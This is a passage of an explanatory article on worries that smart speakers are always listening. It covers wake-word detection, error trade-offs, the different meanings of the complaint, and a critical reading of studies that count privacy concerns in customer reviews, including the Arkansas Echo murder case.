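# Worries that voice assistants are always listening: what customer reviews and complaints show, 2014 to 2026

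## How a smart speaker listens and what a customer review can show

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, software that carries out spoken requests such as playing a song, setting a timer or giving the weather. Amazon opened the market in November 2014, when it began selling the Echo by invitation. The Echo's assistant responds to the name Alexa. The speaker went on sale to the general American public in 2015, and Google's rival, the Google Home, followed in 2016, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*. Apple announced its HomePod in 2017 and started selling it early in 2018. By 2019 about a quarter of American households owned a smart speaker. In Britain the figure was at least one in five, according to the *Snapshot Paper* (2019) from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body to the British government.

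Smart speakers wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", before they start sending speech to the company. They have to keep their microphones on to detect it. Since the Echo appeared, some buyers have written in their reviews that the device spies on them. It is hard to tell from reviews whether that worry has grown. A reviewer who writes "It is always listening" may mean that the microphone is always on, which is true, or that the device sends everything it hears to the company, which is false. Reviews also come mostly from people who were willing to have a smart speaker at home.

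### From the microphone to the cloud

The microphones turn sound in the room into a stream of numbers. The device holds only the latest part of that stream in a small temporary memory called a buffer, and keeps writing new sound over the old. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), a paper for business customers, states that an Echo writes none of this audio to permanent storage. According to the *Snapshot Paper*, a buffer typically holds the last few seconds. Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* describes much the same arrangement, in which snippets of a few seconds don't reach Google unless the device detects an activation.

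A program on the device, the wake-word detector, scans the buffer. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) found that the Echo's model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes and used about half the time of a modest 1 GHz processor. A model like that recognises a few designated words and could not transcribe a conversation, which counts against the idea that the Echo itself understands everything people say near it. The Echo might still be able to send everything, since uploading sound doesn't require understanding it.

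Apple has explained the inside of such a detector, the one that waits for "Hey Siri" on its phones. The phone takes 16,000 sound samples a second and cuts them into frames of about a hundredth of a second. A neural network looks at some twenty frames at a time and estimates how well they match each of about twenty classes of speech sound. The detector then adds these estimates up along the phrase:

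F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here i is a position in the phrase and t is a moment in time. q(i, t) measures how well the sound at that moment fits that position, s is the penalty for staying on the same sound, and m is the penalty for moving on to the next. The running score F rises only when the right sounds arrive in the right order at a plausible pace. If the score at the end of the phrase passes a threshold, Siri wakes.

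When an Echo detects its wake word, it connects to Amazon's servers ("the cloud") and turns its light ring blue. It streams audio from a fraction of a second before the wake word until Amazon's software determines that the person has finished speaking. Meanwhile, larger programs in the cloud check for the wake word again. If they confirm it, the software turns the speech into text, works out the request and sends back a reply. Otherwise, Amazon stops processing the audio. This second check limits the effects of a false detection, but it happens after the audio has left the house.

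According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, customers can play back and delete their stored recordings, including those the device made by mistake. They can have Amazon delete them all after 3 or 18 months, or choose to save no recordings, in which case Amazon still keeps the written transcripts for 30 days. Google does not keep audio from Google Assistant by default. For its newer assistant, Gemini for Home, Google keeps saved activity such as voice queries for 18 months by default, according to *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

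Two features are supposed to reassure the owner. One is the microphone button. Amazon wired the Echo so that power can go either to the microphones or to a red light on the button, never to both, and software cannot switch the microphones back on. Few buyers can check the wiring, but an engineer could open the device and test the claim, which makes it better evidence than a promise in a privacy policy. The other is a light that comes on during streaming, which helps only someone who is looking at it. The *Snapshot Paper* took the media's surprise over stray recordings as a sign that such signals do not always alert users. Owners can also turn on a sound, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

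The rule "no wake word, no upload" has exceptions. If Alexa asks a question back, the Echo streams the answer without a new wake word. Follow-Up Mode does the same for a run of requests, and Amazon lets owners set some models to react to a smoke alarm or breaking glass. (Some owners could also have the device itself turn speech into text, an option that Amazon withdrew in 2025. That concerned what happens after the wake word; detection of the wake word remains on the device.)

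### Why the detector must make mistakes

Somebody who mumbles "Alexa" from behind a running tap may earn a lower score than a clear "Alex" on the television. Apple gives "are you serious" and "in Syria today" as phrases that can wake Siri. Because the scores of real and false wake words overlap, any threshold lets some errors through on each side. Call the threshold θ:

missed wake words = P(score < θ, given that somebody said the wake word)

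accidental activations per hour = n × P(score ≥ θ, given that nobody did)

where n is the number of times an hour that the detector has something to judge. Raise θ and the device ignores its owner more often. Lower it and the device records more often when nobody called it.

Apple counts misses as a fraction of attempts but accidental activations by the hour, and points out that there is therefore no natural point at which the two error rates are equal. The company has to decide how many missed requests to accept to prevent one unwanted recording. Google lets households make part of that decision with a setting that makes its speakers more or less sensitive to "Hey Google".

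Better detectors ease the trade-off between accidental activations and missed wake words. *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020) tested a design that accepts a high early score immediately and otherwise checks again after a little more sound. With accidental activations held to one per 100 hours, this cut missed wake words by 66% but made the average delay 17% longer. Recognising the owner's voice also helps. In *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017), it reduced false activations by a factor of five to ten and raised the miss rate by less than one percentage point. But that result is for phones, which have one owner, while a kitchen speaker also has to answer children and guests.

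Apple tests its detector on thousands of hours of recordings because it wants to measure rates as low as one accidental activation a week. Suppose a smart speaker managed that. Ten million of them would still make ten million unwanted recordings a week, before any check in the cloud, so even a very good device would supply plenty of customers with a story for a review. (Researchers have measured the actual rates by playing television programmes to the devices.)

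### Five meanings of "it is listening"

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users and found that people differed on when the devices listen and when they record. One non-user thought a speaker could record what they said but added, "I don't think it's intelligent enough to remember." One user assumed that his speaker recorded everything. Others reasoned that this would take too much storage, but Lau and colleagues note that a company could still be compelled to collect everything about a few chosen people.

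At least five different complaints can hide in the one phrase.

1. The microphone is on. This is true of any smart speaker that nobody has muted, and the companies say so. Many reviewers who write "always listening" mean something stronger, that the device records at all times. The *Snapshot Paper* rejected that stronger claim as a description of how the major assistants work.

2. The device records by accident. Amazon and Google both admit that it happens. Amazon's own examples are the name "Alex" and somebody saying "Alexa" on the radio.

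3. The company keeps the recordings. Here the device may have worked perfectly. In February 2019, when permanent storage was the default, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 American owners about recordings drawn at random from their own accounts. Almost half had not known that Amazon or Google was keeping them.

4. Staff hear them. Amazon has people examine what it calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions in order to train its systems, and Google allows employees and "trusted third parties" access to conversation history. Few customers knew of such staff listening before the press reports of April 2019.

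5. The company uses them for advertising, or gives them to the police. Google may use the text of a spoken request to choose adverts, depending on the user's settings. Amazon gives the example of a customer who orders paper towels by voice and then meets adverts for cleaning products. As for the police, Amazon told business customers in 2018 that it discloses their content to governments only when the law or a binding order requires it.

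The distinctions matter because each complaint depends on different facts and has different remedies. The microphone button stops new recordings, including accidental ones, but doesn't delete old ones. Deleting old recordings leaves the microphone on. Customers can opt out of personalised adverts, but the only way to keep account data from being disclosed under a court order is to leave none in the account.

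People also worry about some privacy risks more than others. Lutz and Newlands (2021), in *Privacy and smart speakers*, asked British owners in late 2019 to rate seven kinds of privacy concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). Among the 263 Echo users, concern about contractors averaged 3.14 and concern about other members of the household only 1.69. The survey began some months after the press reports about staff listening, and those reports may well have raised the figure for contractors. Even so, a single question about "privacy" would have hidden a large difference.

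An invented review that reads "Returned it. Always listening." could belong under any of the five headings, and a reader would have to ask the writer which one. Longer reviews are easier to sort, but many combine several complaints, as when a customer talks about cat food, sees an advert for it and concludes that the device records all day.

### What a review is evidence of

Researchers can learn what someone thinks about privacy from a review only if that person, who has usually bought the device, chose to review it and to mention privacy. Some people are more likely than others to take each of these three steps.

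Reviews probably distort the picture most by leaving out people who choose not to buy a smart speaker. Of the 17 non-users whom Lau and colleagues interviewed, eight had avoided smart speakers because of privacy and security concerns. People like them rarely write reviews, unless they received a speaker as a gift or changed their minds after buying one. The interviews show that some people refuse speakers for these reasons, but a sample of 17 people from one metropolitan area can't show how common this is.

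A second distortion comes from who chooses to write reviews. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that customers with extreme opinions are more likely to post one. A buyer who is mildly uneasy about the microphone and mildly likes the timer tends to post nothing. Reviews could therefore overstate or understate privacy worries, since delighted and furious customers are both overrepresented.

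A review that doesn't mention privacy is also hard to interpret. Most of the users Lau and colleagues interviewed seldom raised the subject themselves. When asked, most said they weren't worried because they had nothing to hide or because they trusted the company. A reviewer who writes only about sound quality may be unworried about privacy, may be resigned, or may just think that reviews are for discussing sound quality.

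Reviews are also better evidence of what customers believe than of what the speakers do. A customer who reports that the speaker answered the television has seen something happen, and can look for the recording in the account's history. But a customer who reports that it records everything is usually making an inference. A thousand reviews repeating that claim would show that a thousand customers believed it or had heard it, without making it more likely to be true.

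### Counting concern reviews

To follow the worry over time, researchers first have to identify the concern reviews, meaning those that a study has labelled as raising a privacy or security concern. The concern share is the number of concern reviews divided by the number of all reviews collected. Reading a hundred thousand reviews would take too long, so researchers often begin with a keyword dictionary, a fixed list of words that may signal such a concern. As with a wake-word detector, catching more of the real cases tends to mean catching more false ones too. This is a trade-off between recall and precision, and Apple uses the same terms for its later Siri system, in which a "high-recall" detector lets through anything that might be the phrase and a "high-precision" checker rejects the mistakes.

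An invented example shows what the two words mean. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reviews raise a concern, so the true concern share is 4%. A dictionary containing "privacy", "spy" and "listening" flags 50 reviews, of which 30 raise a concern and 20 contain phrases like "great for listening to jazz". The dictionary misses the other ten reviews that raise a concern, including "it creeps me out, so it lives in a drawer".

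- Precision is the fraction of flagged reviews that do raise a concern: 30 ÷ 50 = 60%.
- Recall is the fraction of reviews raising a concern that the method flags: 30 ÷ 40 = 75%.

A study that counted every flagged review would report a concern share of 5%. One that read the flagged reviews and threw out the false hits would report 3%. If researchers know both rates, they can recover the right answer:

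concern share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall = 5% × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 4%

They often do not know recall, because measuring it means reading a good sample of the reviews that the dictionary did *not* flag.

This undercount is tolerable for a single year but can distort a trend. Suppose that 40 reviews in 1,000 raise a concern the next year too, but customers have picked up the word "spying" from newspapers and now use it where they used to write "creepy". The dictionary now catches 36 of the 40, up from 30. A study that counts these matches would report that the concern share rose from 3% to 3.6%, an increase of a fifth, when only the vocabulary had changed. Changing the denominator can also mislead, because a study that collects one-star reviews will find a larger share than one that collects all reviews, and the two figures do not make a time series.

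### Four trends that can part company

"Concern is rising" can mean that more reviews express concern, that a larger share of reviews do, that their tone is more worried, or that the population is more worried. The number of reviews that express concern tends to grow with sales. If a product gets five times as many reviews and the share that express concern halves, there are still two and a half times as many of them, and a journalist looking for examples will easily find enough for an article.

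The tone of reviews can change even if customers mention the microphone as often as before. They might start to joke about it, writing "love it, even if Amazon hears me sing" instead of "threw it in the bin". Whether such a joke counts as a concern review depends on the labelling rule, and a study that uses star ratings to measure worry would probably miss it.

The concern share can fall while worry in the population rises. Suppose 200 of 1,000 shoppers are worried about being overheard. Half the worried shoppers buy a smart speaker, and so do half the others, so 100 of the 500 buyers are worried, or 20%. A year later, 300 of 1,000 shoppers are worried, but they take the worry more seriously and only 50 of them buy, along with 350 of the other 700. Worry has risen from 20% to 30% among shoppers but fallen to 12.5% among buyers (50 of 400). If worried buyers are as ready to write about it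 as before, the concern share will fall too. A survey that includes people without a smart speaker could detect the rise in worry that doesn't show up in reviews.

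## What buyers wrote in the first three years, 2014 to 2017

We need a starting level to judge whether the worry has grown. For the first three years, one comes from a short conference paper by two MIT researchers, *Consumer Attitudes Towards Privacy and Security in Home Assistants*. Fruchter and Liccardi (2018) searched 109,536 smart speaker reviews and found a word related to privacy or security in 2,237 of them, or 2.04%. The share of reviews that expressed concern could be well above or below that.

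### How they counted

The reviews come from the websites of Amazon, Best Buy, Target and Walmart and date from 6 November 2014 to 1 January 2018. They cover five devices: Amazon's original Echo, the smaller Echo Dot, the Echo Show (which has a screen and a camera), the Google Home and the Google Home Mini. Fruchter and Liccardi kept only reviews the shop had tagged as coming from a verified purchaser. This excludes people who post a protest without owning the device, but it also makes the sample even less representative of shoppers who decided not to buy one.

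They then wrote a keyword dictionary of 53 words and phrases. Some were obvious, such as "privacy", "spy", "hack" and "creepy". Others came from the news, such as "NSA", the American electronic spying agency, and "Snowden", the contractor who exposed its programmes in 2013. Software reduced the words in each review to their roots, so that "spying" would match "spy". The researchers deliberately made the list too broad, because at least two people would read every flagged review and could discard false matches, but nobody would check the reviews it missed.

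As a check, they ran a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. It finds groups of words that tend to appear together and treats each review as a mixture of those groups, such as perhaps 70% music, 20% setup and 10% presents. It found a privacy or security topic in 5,908 reviews, or 5.39%. But the model could not separate digital security from physical security, so it might have counted a review that praised Alexa for locking the front door. The paper calls both figures upper bounds. It does not report whether anyone read the reviews that only the model picked out, of which there were at least 3,671, so we don't know what share of the relevant reviews the dictionary found.

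### What worried the reviewers

The paper sorts the complaints into data collection, "creepy" behaviour, and "privacy thresholds", its term for events that crossed a reviewer's personal limit. It gives most of its counts as shares of the 2,237 flagged reviews, which makes them look large. The last column below converts them into shares of all the reviews collected. A review can count in more than one row.

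| What the review contained | Reviews | Share of flagged reviews | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one keyword | 2,237 | 100% | 2.04% |
| More than one keyword | 894 | 40.0% | 0.82% |
| Data-related words or topics | 214 | 9.6% | 0.20% |
| Doubt about what the device collects | 31 | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| "Creepiness" in some form | 134 | 6.0% | 0.12% |
| The device as a spy | 55 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
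| Creepiness or crossed limits in a positive review | 99 | 4.4% | 0.09% |

Reviewers who wrote about data often didn't know what the device collected, and resented not knowing. "Amazon has not been forthcoming with what data this picks up," wrote one. Another expected the cloud to "get hacked one of these days". One reviewer complained that Alexa had copied the contacts from their phone, and that a customer service representative "admitted that she could see all my contacts". Some reviewers suggested remedies, and one would have felt better if Amazon had included a legal statement that the device did not record.

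The "creepy" reviews come closer to the worry about listening. These reviewers feared that the speaker would overhear private conversations or pass them on to outsiders. "I wanted a smart alarm clock but purchased a SPY," one complained. Some feared the NSA and others feared advertisers. One reviewer believed that adverts on their computer were based on conversations at home.

There is no separate count for the third group. According to the paper, stories of a crossed limit were especially common among the 894 reviews with more than one keyword, but a review that said "arrived with physical damage" would contain two keywords and no such story. In one of the stories, a reviewer found a recording of their son talking and unplugged the speaker the next day. Another reviewer worried about a pending court case, probably the Arkansas murder case in which investigators wanted an Echo's recordings.

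Many reviewers saw a privacy problem and kept the speaker anyway. One wrote, "Let em spy. I like the convenience more than my privacy," and another called the device "creepy but amazingly priceless". The topic model classed 1,584 of the flagged reviews, or 71%, as positive. That may mean people who worry about privacy are mostly happy with their speakers, but positive reviews that the dictionary flagged by mistake would also raise the figure.

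We know less about people who abandoned or returned their devices. Fruchter and Liccardi write that frustration over data often leads users to do so, but they give no number. The reviewer they quote was still undecided, because "my personal data is on this device".

None of these counts shows how many reviewers thought the speaker was always listening. The paper quotes several who did, but spreads them across the three groups.

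### A dictionary without "listen"

The dictionary has no entry for "listen", "record", "hear", "microphone" or "eavesdrop", so it would have missed a review that read only "Returned it. Always listening." The reviews that the paper quotes on the subject were in the sample because they also used a listed word, such as "private" or "creepy". The researchers may have left out "listen" because so many reviews mention listening to music, but the dictionary is weakest at detecting the complaint that people associate with these devices.

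The keyword search also matches reviews that have nothing to do with privacy. "Damage", "loss", "protection" and "insurance" belong in reviews about broken parcels and extended warranties. "Storage" may refer to music files, and a "track" is usually a song. "Law" could match "mother-in-law", and "police" could match a mention of the band The Police.

It is unclear whether the two readers removed such cases. The paper says that they could discard false hits, but then describes the 2,237 as reviews that "mentioned at least one keyword". It doesn't report how many reviews they discarded or how often they agreed. Many false hits may have stayed in, since privacy was the predominant topic among the flagged reviews but occurred in just under 10% of them. The rest must have been about security or about nothing relevant. But a yield of 2% seems low for a list that contains "track", "law" and "data",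 so somebody may have already removed some of the matches.

The formula for correcting a flagged share shows how much depends on this. If 30% of the flagged reviews raised a concern and the dictionary caught 60% of all such reviews, the true concern share was

2.04% × 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 1.0%

If 90% of them did and the dictionary caught only half, it was

2.04% × 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 3.7%

Both pairs of rates are invented, and the paper rules out neither. Protick, Peddinti and colleagues later used a language model for a similar task. In *LLM-Powered Analysis of IoT User Reviews* (2026), they regard keyword filters as prone to both kinds of error.

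### Totals that disagree

The paper gives the flagged share for each device in both a table and a bar chart, and the two don't match. The counts in brackets are each share multiplied by the number of reviews.

| Device | Reviews | Flagged share in the table | Flagged share in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 4,598 | 2.1% (97) | 1.9% (87) |
| Echo Dot | 84,080 | 2.4% (2,018) | 2.2% (1,850) |
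| Echo Show | 4,928 | 7.2% (355) | 6.1% (301) |
| Google Home | 9,311 | 3.1% (289) | 2.8% (261) |
| Google Home Mini | 6,619 | 1.6% (106) | 1.4% (93) |

The table implies about 2,860 flagged reviews and the chart about 2,590, while the text gives 2,237. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since it could change the Echo Dot's count by only about 40 and the others by much less. Perhaps the figures come from different stages of the work, with more false hits removed at each stage, but this isn't stated in the paper. The disagreement hardly matters for a rough estimate, because all three versions put the flagged share between 2.0% and 2.6%. But a difference of half a percentage point between this study and a later one could come from this inconsistency rather than a trend.

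One of the paper's statistical claims also looks wrong. It says that the share did not vary significantly by device (p > 0.1) apart from the Echo Show. Yet the chart has the Google Home at twice the share of the Google Home Mini, on thousands of reviews each. The usual test for comparing two shares divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.028 − 0.014) ÷ √[0.0222 × 0.9778 × (1/9,311 + 1/6,619)] ≈ 5.9

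Here 0.0222 is the flagged share for the two devices together. Statisticians conventionally treat anything above about 2 as significant. The paper doesn't name the test it used.

Rates also differed by shop. For each of Amazon's three devices, Amazon's own customers used a word on the list more often than Best Buy's did: 2.4% against 1.5% for the Echo, 2.6% against 1.8% for the Echo Dot, and 7.4% against 5.9% for the Echo Show. The study has no Amazon reviews of Google's speakers, which Amazon didn't sell, so the overall figures make Google's speakers look slightly better by comparison. Among Best Buy customers, the rate for the Google Home was 2.9%, well above the Echo and the Echo Dot. The rate for the Google Home Mini was only 1.5%, so distrust of Google doesn't easily explain the Home's higher rate.

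### The speaker with a camera

The Echo Show's higher share is the clearest result in the paper. It appears in both sets of figures and at every shop that sold the device, although Target's 11% is just two reviews out of 18. Fruchter and Liccardi describe the Show's share as roughly double that of its competitors, which is accurate for the Google Home, but it was nearly three times the Echo Dot's.

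They attribute the difference to the camera. Reading the Show's reviews, they found over 100, about 2% of the total, that discussed the camera, video calls or Drop In, a feature that lets approved contacts connect to the device without anyone answering. One reviewer called Drop In "horrible from a privacy perspective". Another understood why people found it creepy but thought it was helpful for the elderly.

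The camera probably explains a good part of the gap. If the Show had the Echo Dot's share of 2.2%, it would have had about 108 flagged reviews. The chart implies about 301, some 190 more, and reviews about the camera and calling account for roughly half of that difference. Some of the rest may be false hits specific to this device, because the Show can display video from a security camera or a baby monitor, and both "security" and "monitor" are in the dictionary.

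Some families liked the Drop In feature, which others found intrusive. Richards and Kientz (2018), in *Family-Centered Exploration of the Burdens and Benefits of Digital Home Assistants*, collected about 7,200 Amazon reviews of Echo devices that mentioned children or family and read them in random order until they stopped finding new themes, after 205. Privacy was the only one of their nine themes that they classed purely as a burden, but they don't say how many reviewers raised it. They report that nearly a quarter of the family users wrote about using the devices to communicate. One parent with children in the basement wrote "HELLO HOME INTERCOM SYSTEM!!" about Drop In, while some consumers found the feature "creepy".

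### Dates without a trend

Fruchter and Liccardi collected the date of every review but do not report how the reviews changed over time. Their sample would have been poorly suited to that, because most of the reviews date from 2016 and 2017, even though the study period begins in November 2014. The original Echo, the only one of the five devices on sale in 2014 and 2015, supplies 4% of the reviews. The Echo Dot, which Amazon introduced in 2016, supplies 77%.

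They also used only 3,392 of the Echo reviews on Amazon, while *What's up with Privacy?* (2017) had already gathered about 25,000 there. An infographic from the polling company Ipsos, *Let's Ask Alexa* (2018), covers 76,137 customer reviews of the first Echo. The restriction to verified purchases may account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

Anyone tracking the flagged share by month would also have had to account for new products. In the chart's figures, the four devices without a camera had a combined share of 2.2%. Adding the Echo Show, which came out in 2017, raises it to 2.4%. Concern would have appeared to grow by almost a tenth that year even if every kind of buyer had stayed as worried as before.

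Other researchers who read reviews from this period found quite different levels of privacy concern, largely because they counted different things. Ipsos sorted the Echo reviews into ten themes, from features (37%) and sound (20%) down to price (1%), and none of them is privacy. But Ipsos wanted to know what drives five-star ratings, and it might have put a complaint about the microphone under "concept" or "functionality", so its list doesn't show that fewer than 1% of reviewers mentioned privacy.

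At the other extreme, Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Ethnography of Home Use of Digital Personal Assistants*, report 6.5% for a security theme that covers privacy, unexpected activation, trust and feeling safe, which need not be a worry. They collected 27,367 reviews and comments from October 2016 to October 2018, mostly Reddit discussion, and analysed the 3,542 that remained after they removed everything short, technical or off the subject. They present the 6.5% as a share of comments, but their category counts fit only if it is a share of about 4,800 labels, with some comments carrying more than one. Security would then have roughly 310 labels, which is at most about 1.1% of everything collected, even if each label belonged to a different comment. The 6.5% is three times the MIT figure and the 1.1% is about half of it, although only the denominator has changed, and neither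 percentage shows whether people were more worried.

### Jokes, excuses and spies

*The Domestication of Voice-Activated Technology & Eavesmining* (Neville, 2019), a master's thesis from York University in Toronto, collects comments that show more clearly how people wrote about the worry. ("Eavesmining" is Neville's word for eavesdropping combined with data mining.) He studied 73 YouTube videos in which people unpack an Echo and try it out, along with the comments underneath. The commenters include people who had decided against buying, whom a sample of verified purchasers leaves out. But some of the presenters had received free devices from Amazon, and some of the material is later than 2017 because Neville gathered it in January 2019.

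Of the 73 video reviews, 64 ignored privacy, six mentioned it but played it down, and three treated it as a cause for concern. Neville argues that such videos teach viewers to skip the privacy terms, which no presenter advised reading. That is plausible, but he did not measure what viewers did afterwards.

When people did bring up listening, they often joked about it. One commenter asked, "Alexa do you work for the C.I.A?" A popular German presenter said that the device "totally spies on you" and sends everything to the NSA, then admitted that he had no idea. He added that it didn't matter, because his taste in music was no great secret. A researcher would have trouble labelling his remarks, because he raises the concern, withdraws it and excuses it in a few sentences.

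A common excuse was that there was nothing interesting to hear. One commenter wrote, "Ha let em listen. They'll find it really boring at our house." Others argued that phones, televisions and laptops have microphones too, and that nobody makes a fuss about those. The first argument works only if boring people have nothing to lose. The second is a fair point about consistency, but it isn't evidence that the speaker is harmless, and it could equally be a reason to worry about the phone.

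Those who took the threat seriously called the Echo a bug and a "spy machine", and compared it with Big Brother and with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Neville notes that many of them did not separate the company from the state, which he connects with Snowden's disclosures. In the MIT reviews, too, the NSA and targeted adverts appear under one heading. Not everyone who mentioned spying rejected the device. The commenter who joked that the NSA, CIA and FBI should thank Amazon for "installing spy mics in every home" added that he loved the idea of an assistant that is always on.

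Some people worried that someone in their own household was listening. A woman over 60 asked a presenter how to stop her son-in-law from using the Echo to listen to her. He worked in computer security and had moved into her house. The presenter advised her to set up a voice profile so that the device would give her messages only to her. Respondents to Lutz and Newlands' survey had a low average level of worry about household members, but that doesn't reassure someone in her position.

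Reviewers also wrote about Alexa as if it were a person, which makes their tone even harder to judge. *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness* draws on Amazon customer reviews, commercials and press reviews to argue that Alexa is an idealised domestic servant, with the owner as master. A user in the study by Paay and colleagues said "she can be a bit nosey". That could be a complaint about surveillance or an affectionate remark about a member of the household.

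Neville reproduces an exchange in which two commenters argued over what "listening" meant. One insisted that Alexa was off until somebody said its name. The other replied that a device that listens for its name is always listening, and that "it's all about trusting the company". The first conceded this but maintained that Amazon's privacy agreement forbade sharing information with third parties. According to Neville, the agreement allows it.

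One presenter instead experimented by spending an evening at home talking loudly about Swedish Fish, a brand of sweets, and then looking for adverts for them on Amazon's website. He found none and took this as a sign that Amazon wasn't secretly using his conversations for marketing. Neville dismisses the test as ludicrous, which seems harsh, since finding an advert would have been informative. But finding none on one website after one evening doesn't rule out much, because an advert might have appeared later or elsewhere.

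## The Arkansas murder case and privacy mentions after December 2016

Unlike Fruchter and Liccardi, researchers at Arizona State University plotted privacy mentions in reviews over time. Mentions rose from December 2016, when the press reported that police in Arkansas wanted an Echo's recordings for a murder investigation. The researchers suspected that the news had made customers more worried. Some reviewers mentioned the case, but the study gives little reason to think that the news caused the rise.

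### What the police wanted from Amazon

Victor Collins died in a hot tub at his friend James Bates's home in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2015. Authorities treated the death as a homicide, citing signs of a struggle and a clean-up, and charged Bates with first-degree murder in February 2016. Bates denied any involvement. He owned an Echo, which prosecutors claimed had been streaming music around the house and back patio that night, according to Courthouse News.

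Police served Amazon with a search warrant for data covering two days. In a sworn statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Amazon Echo murder case amplifies the question*, the detective said that the Echo records what people say after the wake word, "or possibly at all times". Like many reviewers, the detective was evidently unsure what the device records. KQED's *As We Leave More Digital Tracks, Amazon Echo Factors in Murder Investigation* suggested that the police might be counting on an accidental activation. Amazon handed over Bates's account details and purchase history but withheld the recordings, objecting to "overbroad or otherwise inappropriate demands".

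The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on 27 December 2016. In February 2017 Amazon argued in court that customers' privacy rights and the First Amendment right to free speech protected the recordings. The judge never ruled on this because Bates agreed to let Amazon release the recordings. In March, with both sides' consent, the judge signed an order for 48 hours of recordings "created as a result of interactions" with the Echo, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors dropped the charges in November 2017 because, according to KPBS (2017), the evidence could support more than one reasonable explanation.

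The case did not reveal whether smart speakers record constantly, although VentureBeat wrote when the story broke that it might. There was no trial, and the order covered only recordings that came from interactions with the device.

### The reviews and the plot

Lydia Manikonda, Aditya Deotale and Subbarao Kambhampati posted *What's up with Privacy?* in 2017 and published it in conference proceedings in 2018. They collected 31,235 reviews of the Echo and 6,150 of the Google Home from Amazon, Best Buy and Google Search. They counted four- and five-star reviews as positive and one- to three-star reviews as negative.

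| Reviews | Amazon | Best Buy | Google Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, positive | 20,610 | 4,880 | 912 | 26,402 |
| Echo, negative | 4,510 | 256 | 67 | 4,833 |
| Google Home, positive | 0 | 4,638 | 857 | 5,495 |
| Google Home, negative | 0 | 514 | 141 | 655 |

They report that privacy concerns appeared "predominantly among the negative reviews" from December 2016, and that the pattern was clearer for the Echo than for the Google Home. They do not give the size of the rise. They also do not explain how they decided that a review mentioned privacy, so readers can't estimate precision or recall. The plot covers only the Echo, with one panel for negative reviews and one for positive reviews, so it can't support the comparison with the Google Home.

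It is unclear from the text and captions whether the plot shows the number of reviews that mention privacy or their share of all reviews. The plot may also leave out part of the collection. The paper's chart of reviews by star rating has an axis that stops at 5,000, yet at least 13,201 of the 26,402 positive Echo reviews must have the same number of stars. The researchers also say they may have collected some reviews more than once.

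A topic model of the negative reviews produced three themes, none of them about privacy: limited search features (63.8%), customer service, warranties and wasted money (22.0%), and trouble with the network connection (14.2%). Any privacy complaints were too few to form a theme, so the plot may show a large relative rise in privacy mentions that were still rare.

Some of the worried customers were also fairly happy. One took off a star because the Echo was always listening, explaining that "the reason it isn't 5 stars is the privacy concerns", but a four-star review still counts as positive.

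The researchers also looked for words associated with the phrase "privacy issues" using Word2vec, a method that assigns similar lists of numbers to words used in similar contexts. In negative Echo reviews, these included "unplugged" and "returning". In positive ones, they included "conversation", "unplug" and "hate". The Google Home lists were much shorter, with "noise" and "problem" for positive reviews and only "returned" for negative ones.

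The paper concludes from these lists that the Echo attracted more privacy concerns than the Google Home. But Word2vec measures how similarly people use two words, not how often they complain. The method also needs plenty of text to find reliable associations, and the Google Home had only 655 negative reviews, so the short lists could reflect a lack of data.

### Whether the case caused the rise

Of the three later reviews that the paper quotes, two refer to court proceedings, though neither mentions Bates or Arkansas. A reviewer in January 2017 cited "the recent court revelations" and saw a potential "legal nightmare" for owners and their visitors. Another wrote in May 2017, "I returned my Echo because of privacy concerns. Now judges are issuing subpoenas". The case may have prompted the return, or the customer may already have been worried and taken the case as confirmation. The third reviewer,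 writing in March, complained about the scope of the intrusion on privacy.

Some reviewers had therefore heard of the case. The researchers would need to rule out several other explanations to show that it raised overall concern.

The story came out on 27 December 2016, so only the last five days of that month could contain a reaction to it. If mentions were already rising earlier in December, something else started the rise. The exact date of the change therefore matters, but the paper's text dates it to December and its summary to January 2017. The paper also describes December as the month when a court ordered Amazon to hand over the recordings, but prosecutors had demanded them in a search warrant in August, and the order that produced them came the following March.

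Christmas is the most obvious rival explanation. Amazon (2016) reported that sales of Echo devices on Cyber Monday, a month before the story broke, were more than seven times those of a year earlier. On the day of the story, Amazon (2016) announced that sales for the holiday season were up more than ninefold. The company gave no unit figures, and an analyst complained in Reuters' *Amazon calls 2016 holiday season its best ever; shares rise* that the comparison was with "other numbers that they've never told us". Much of the growth must have come from the new Echo Dot, which cost only $50, and the paper doesn't specify whether its Echo reviews include that model. Still, many people opened an Echo at about the time they could have read about the murder case.

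Since more buyers write more reviews, Christmas alone could have produced the rise if the plot shows counts.

If it shows the share of reviews that mention privacy, Christmas is a weaker explanation but still a possible one. People who receive a speaker as a gift did not choose to put a microphone in their home, and they may be more suspicious of it than people who bought their own. A surge in gifts could therefore raise that share even without the news coverage.

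Monthly shares would also be erratic. The Echo had been on sale for about 31 months by May 2017, the date of the latest review quoted in the paper, so the 4,833 negative reviews average about 156 a month. If about 2% of them mentioned privacy, roughly the share that Fruchter and Liccardi flagged in their own sample, a typical month would have about three mentions, and chance alone would produce six or more in about one month in ten. Negative reviews may mention privacy more often than that, partly because they are longer, and chance would not easily explain a rise that lasted several months. But the paper gives no monthly figures, so we can't check either possibility.

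The Google Home might have helped to separate the effect of the case from that of the season. People also gave Google's speaker as a Christmas present, but it had no part in the investigation. With enough reviews of both products, the researchers could have calculated

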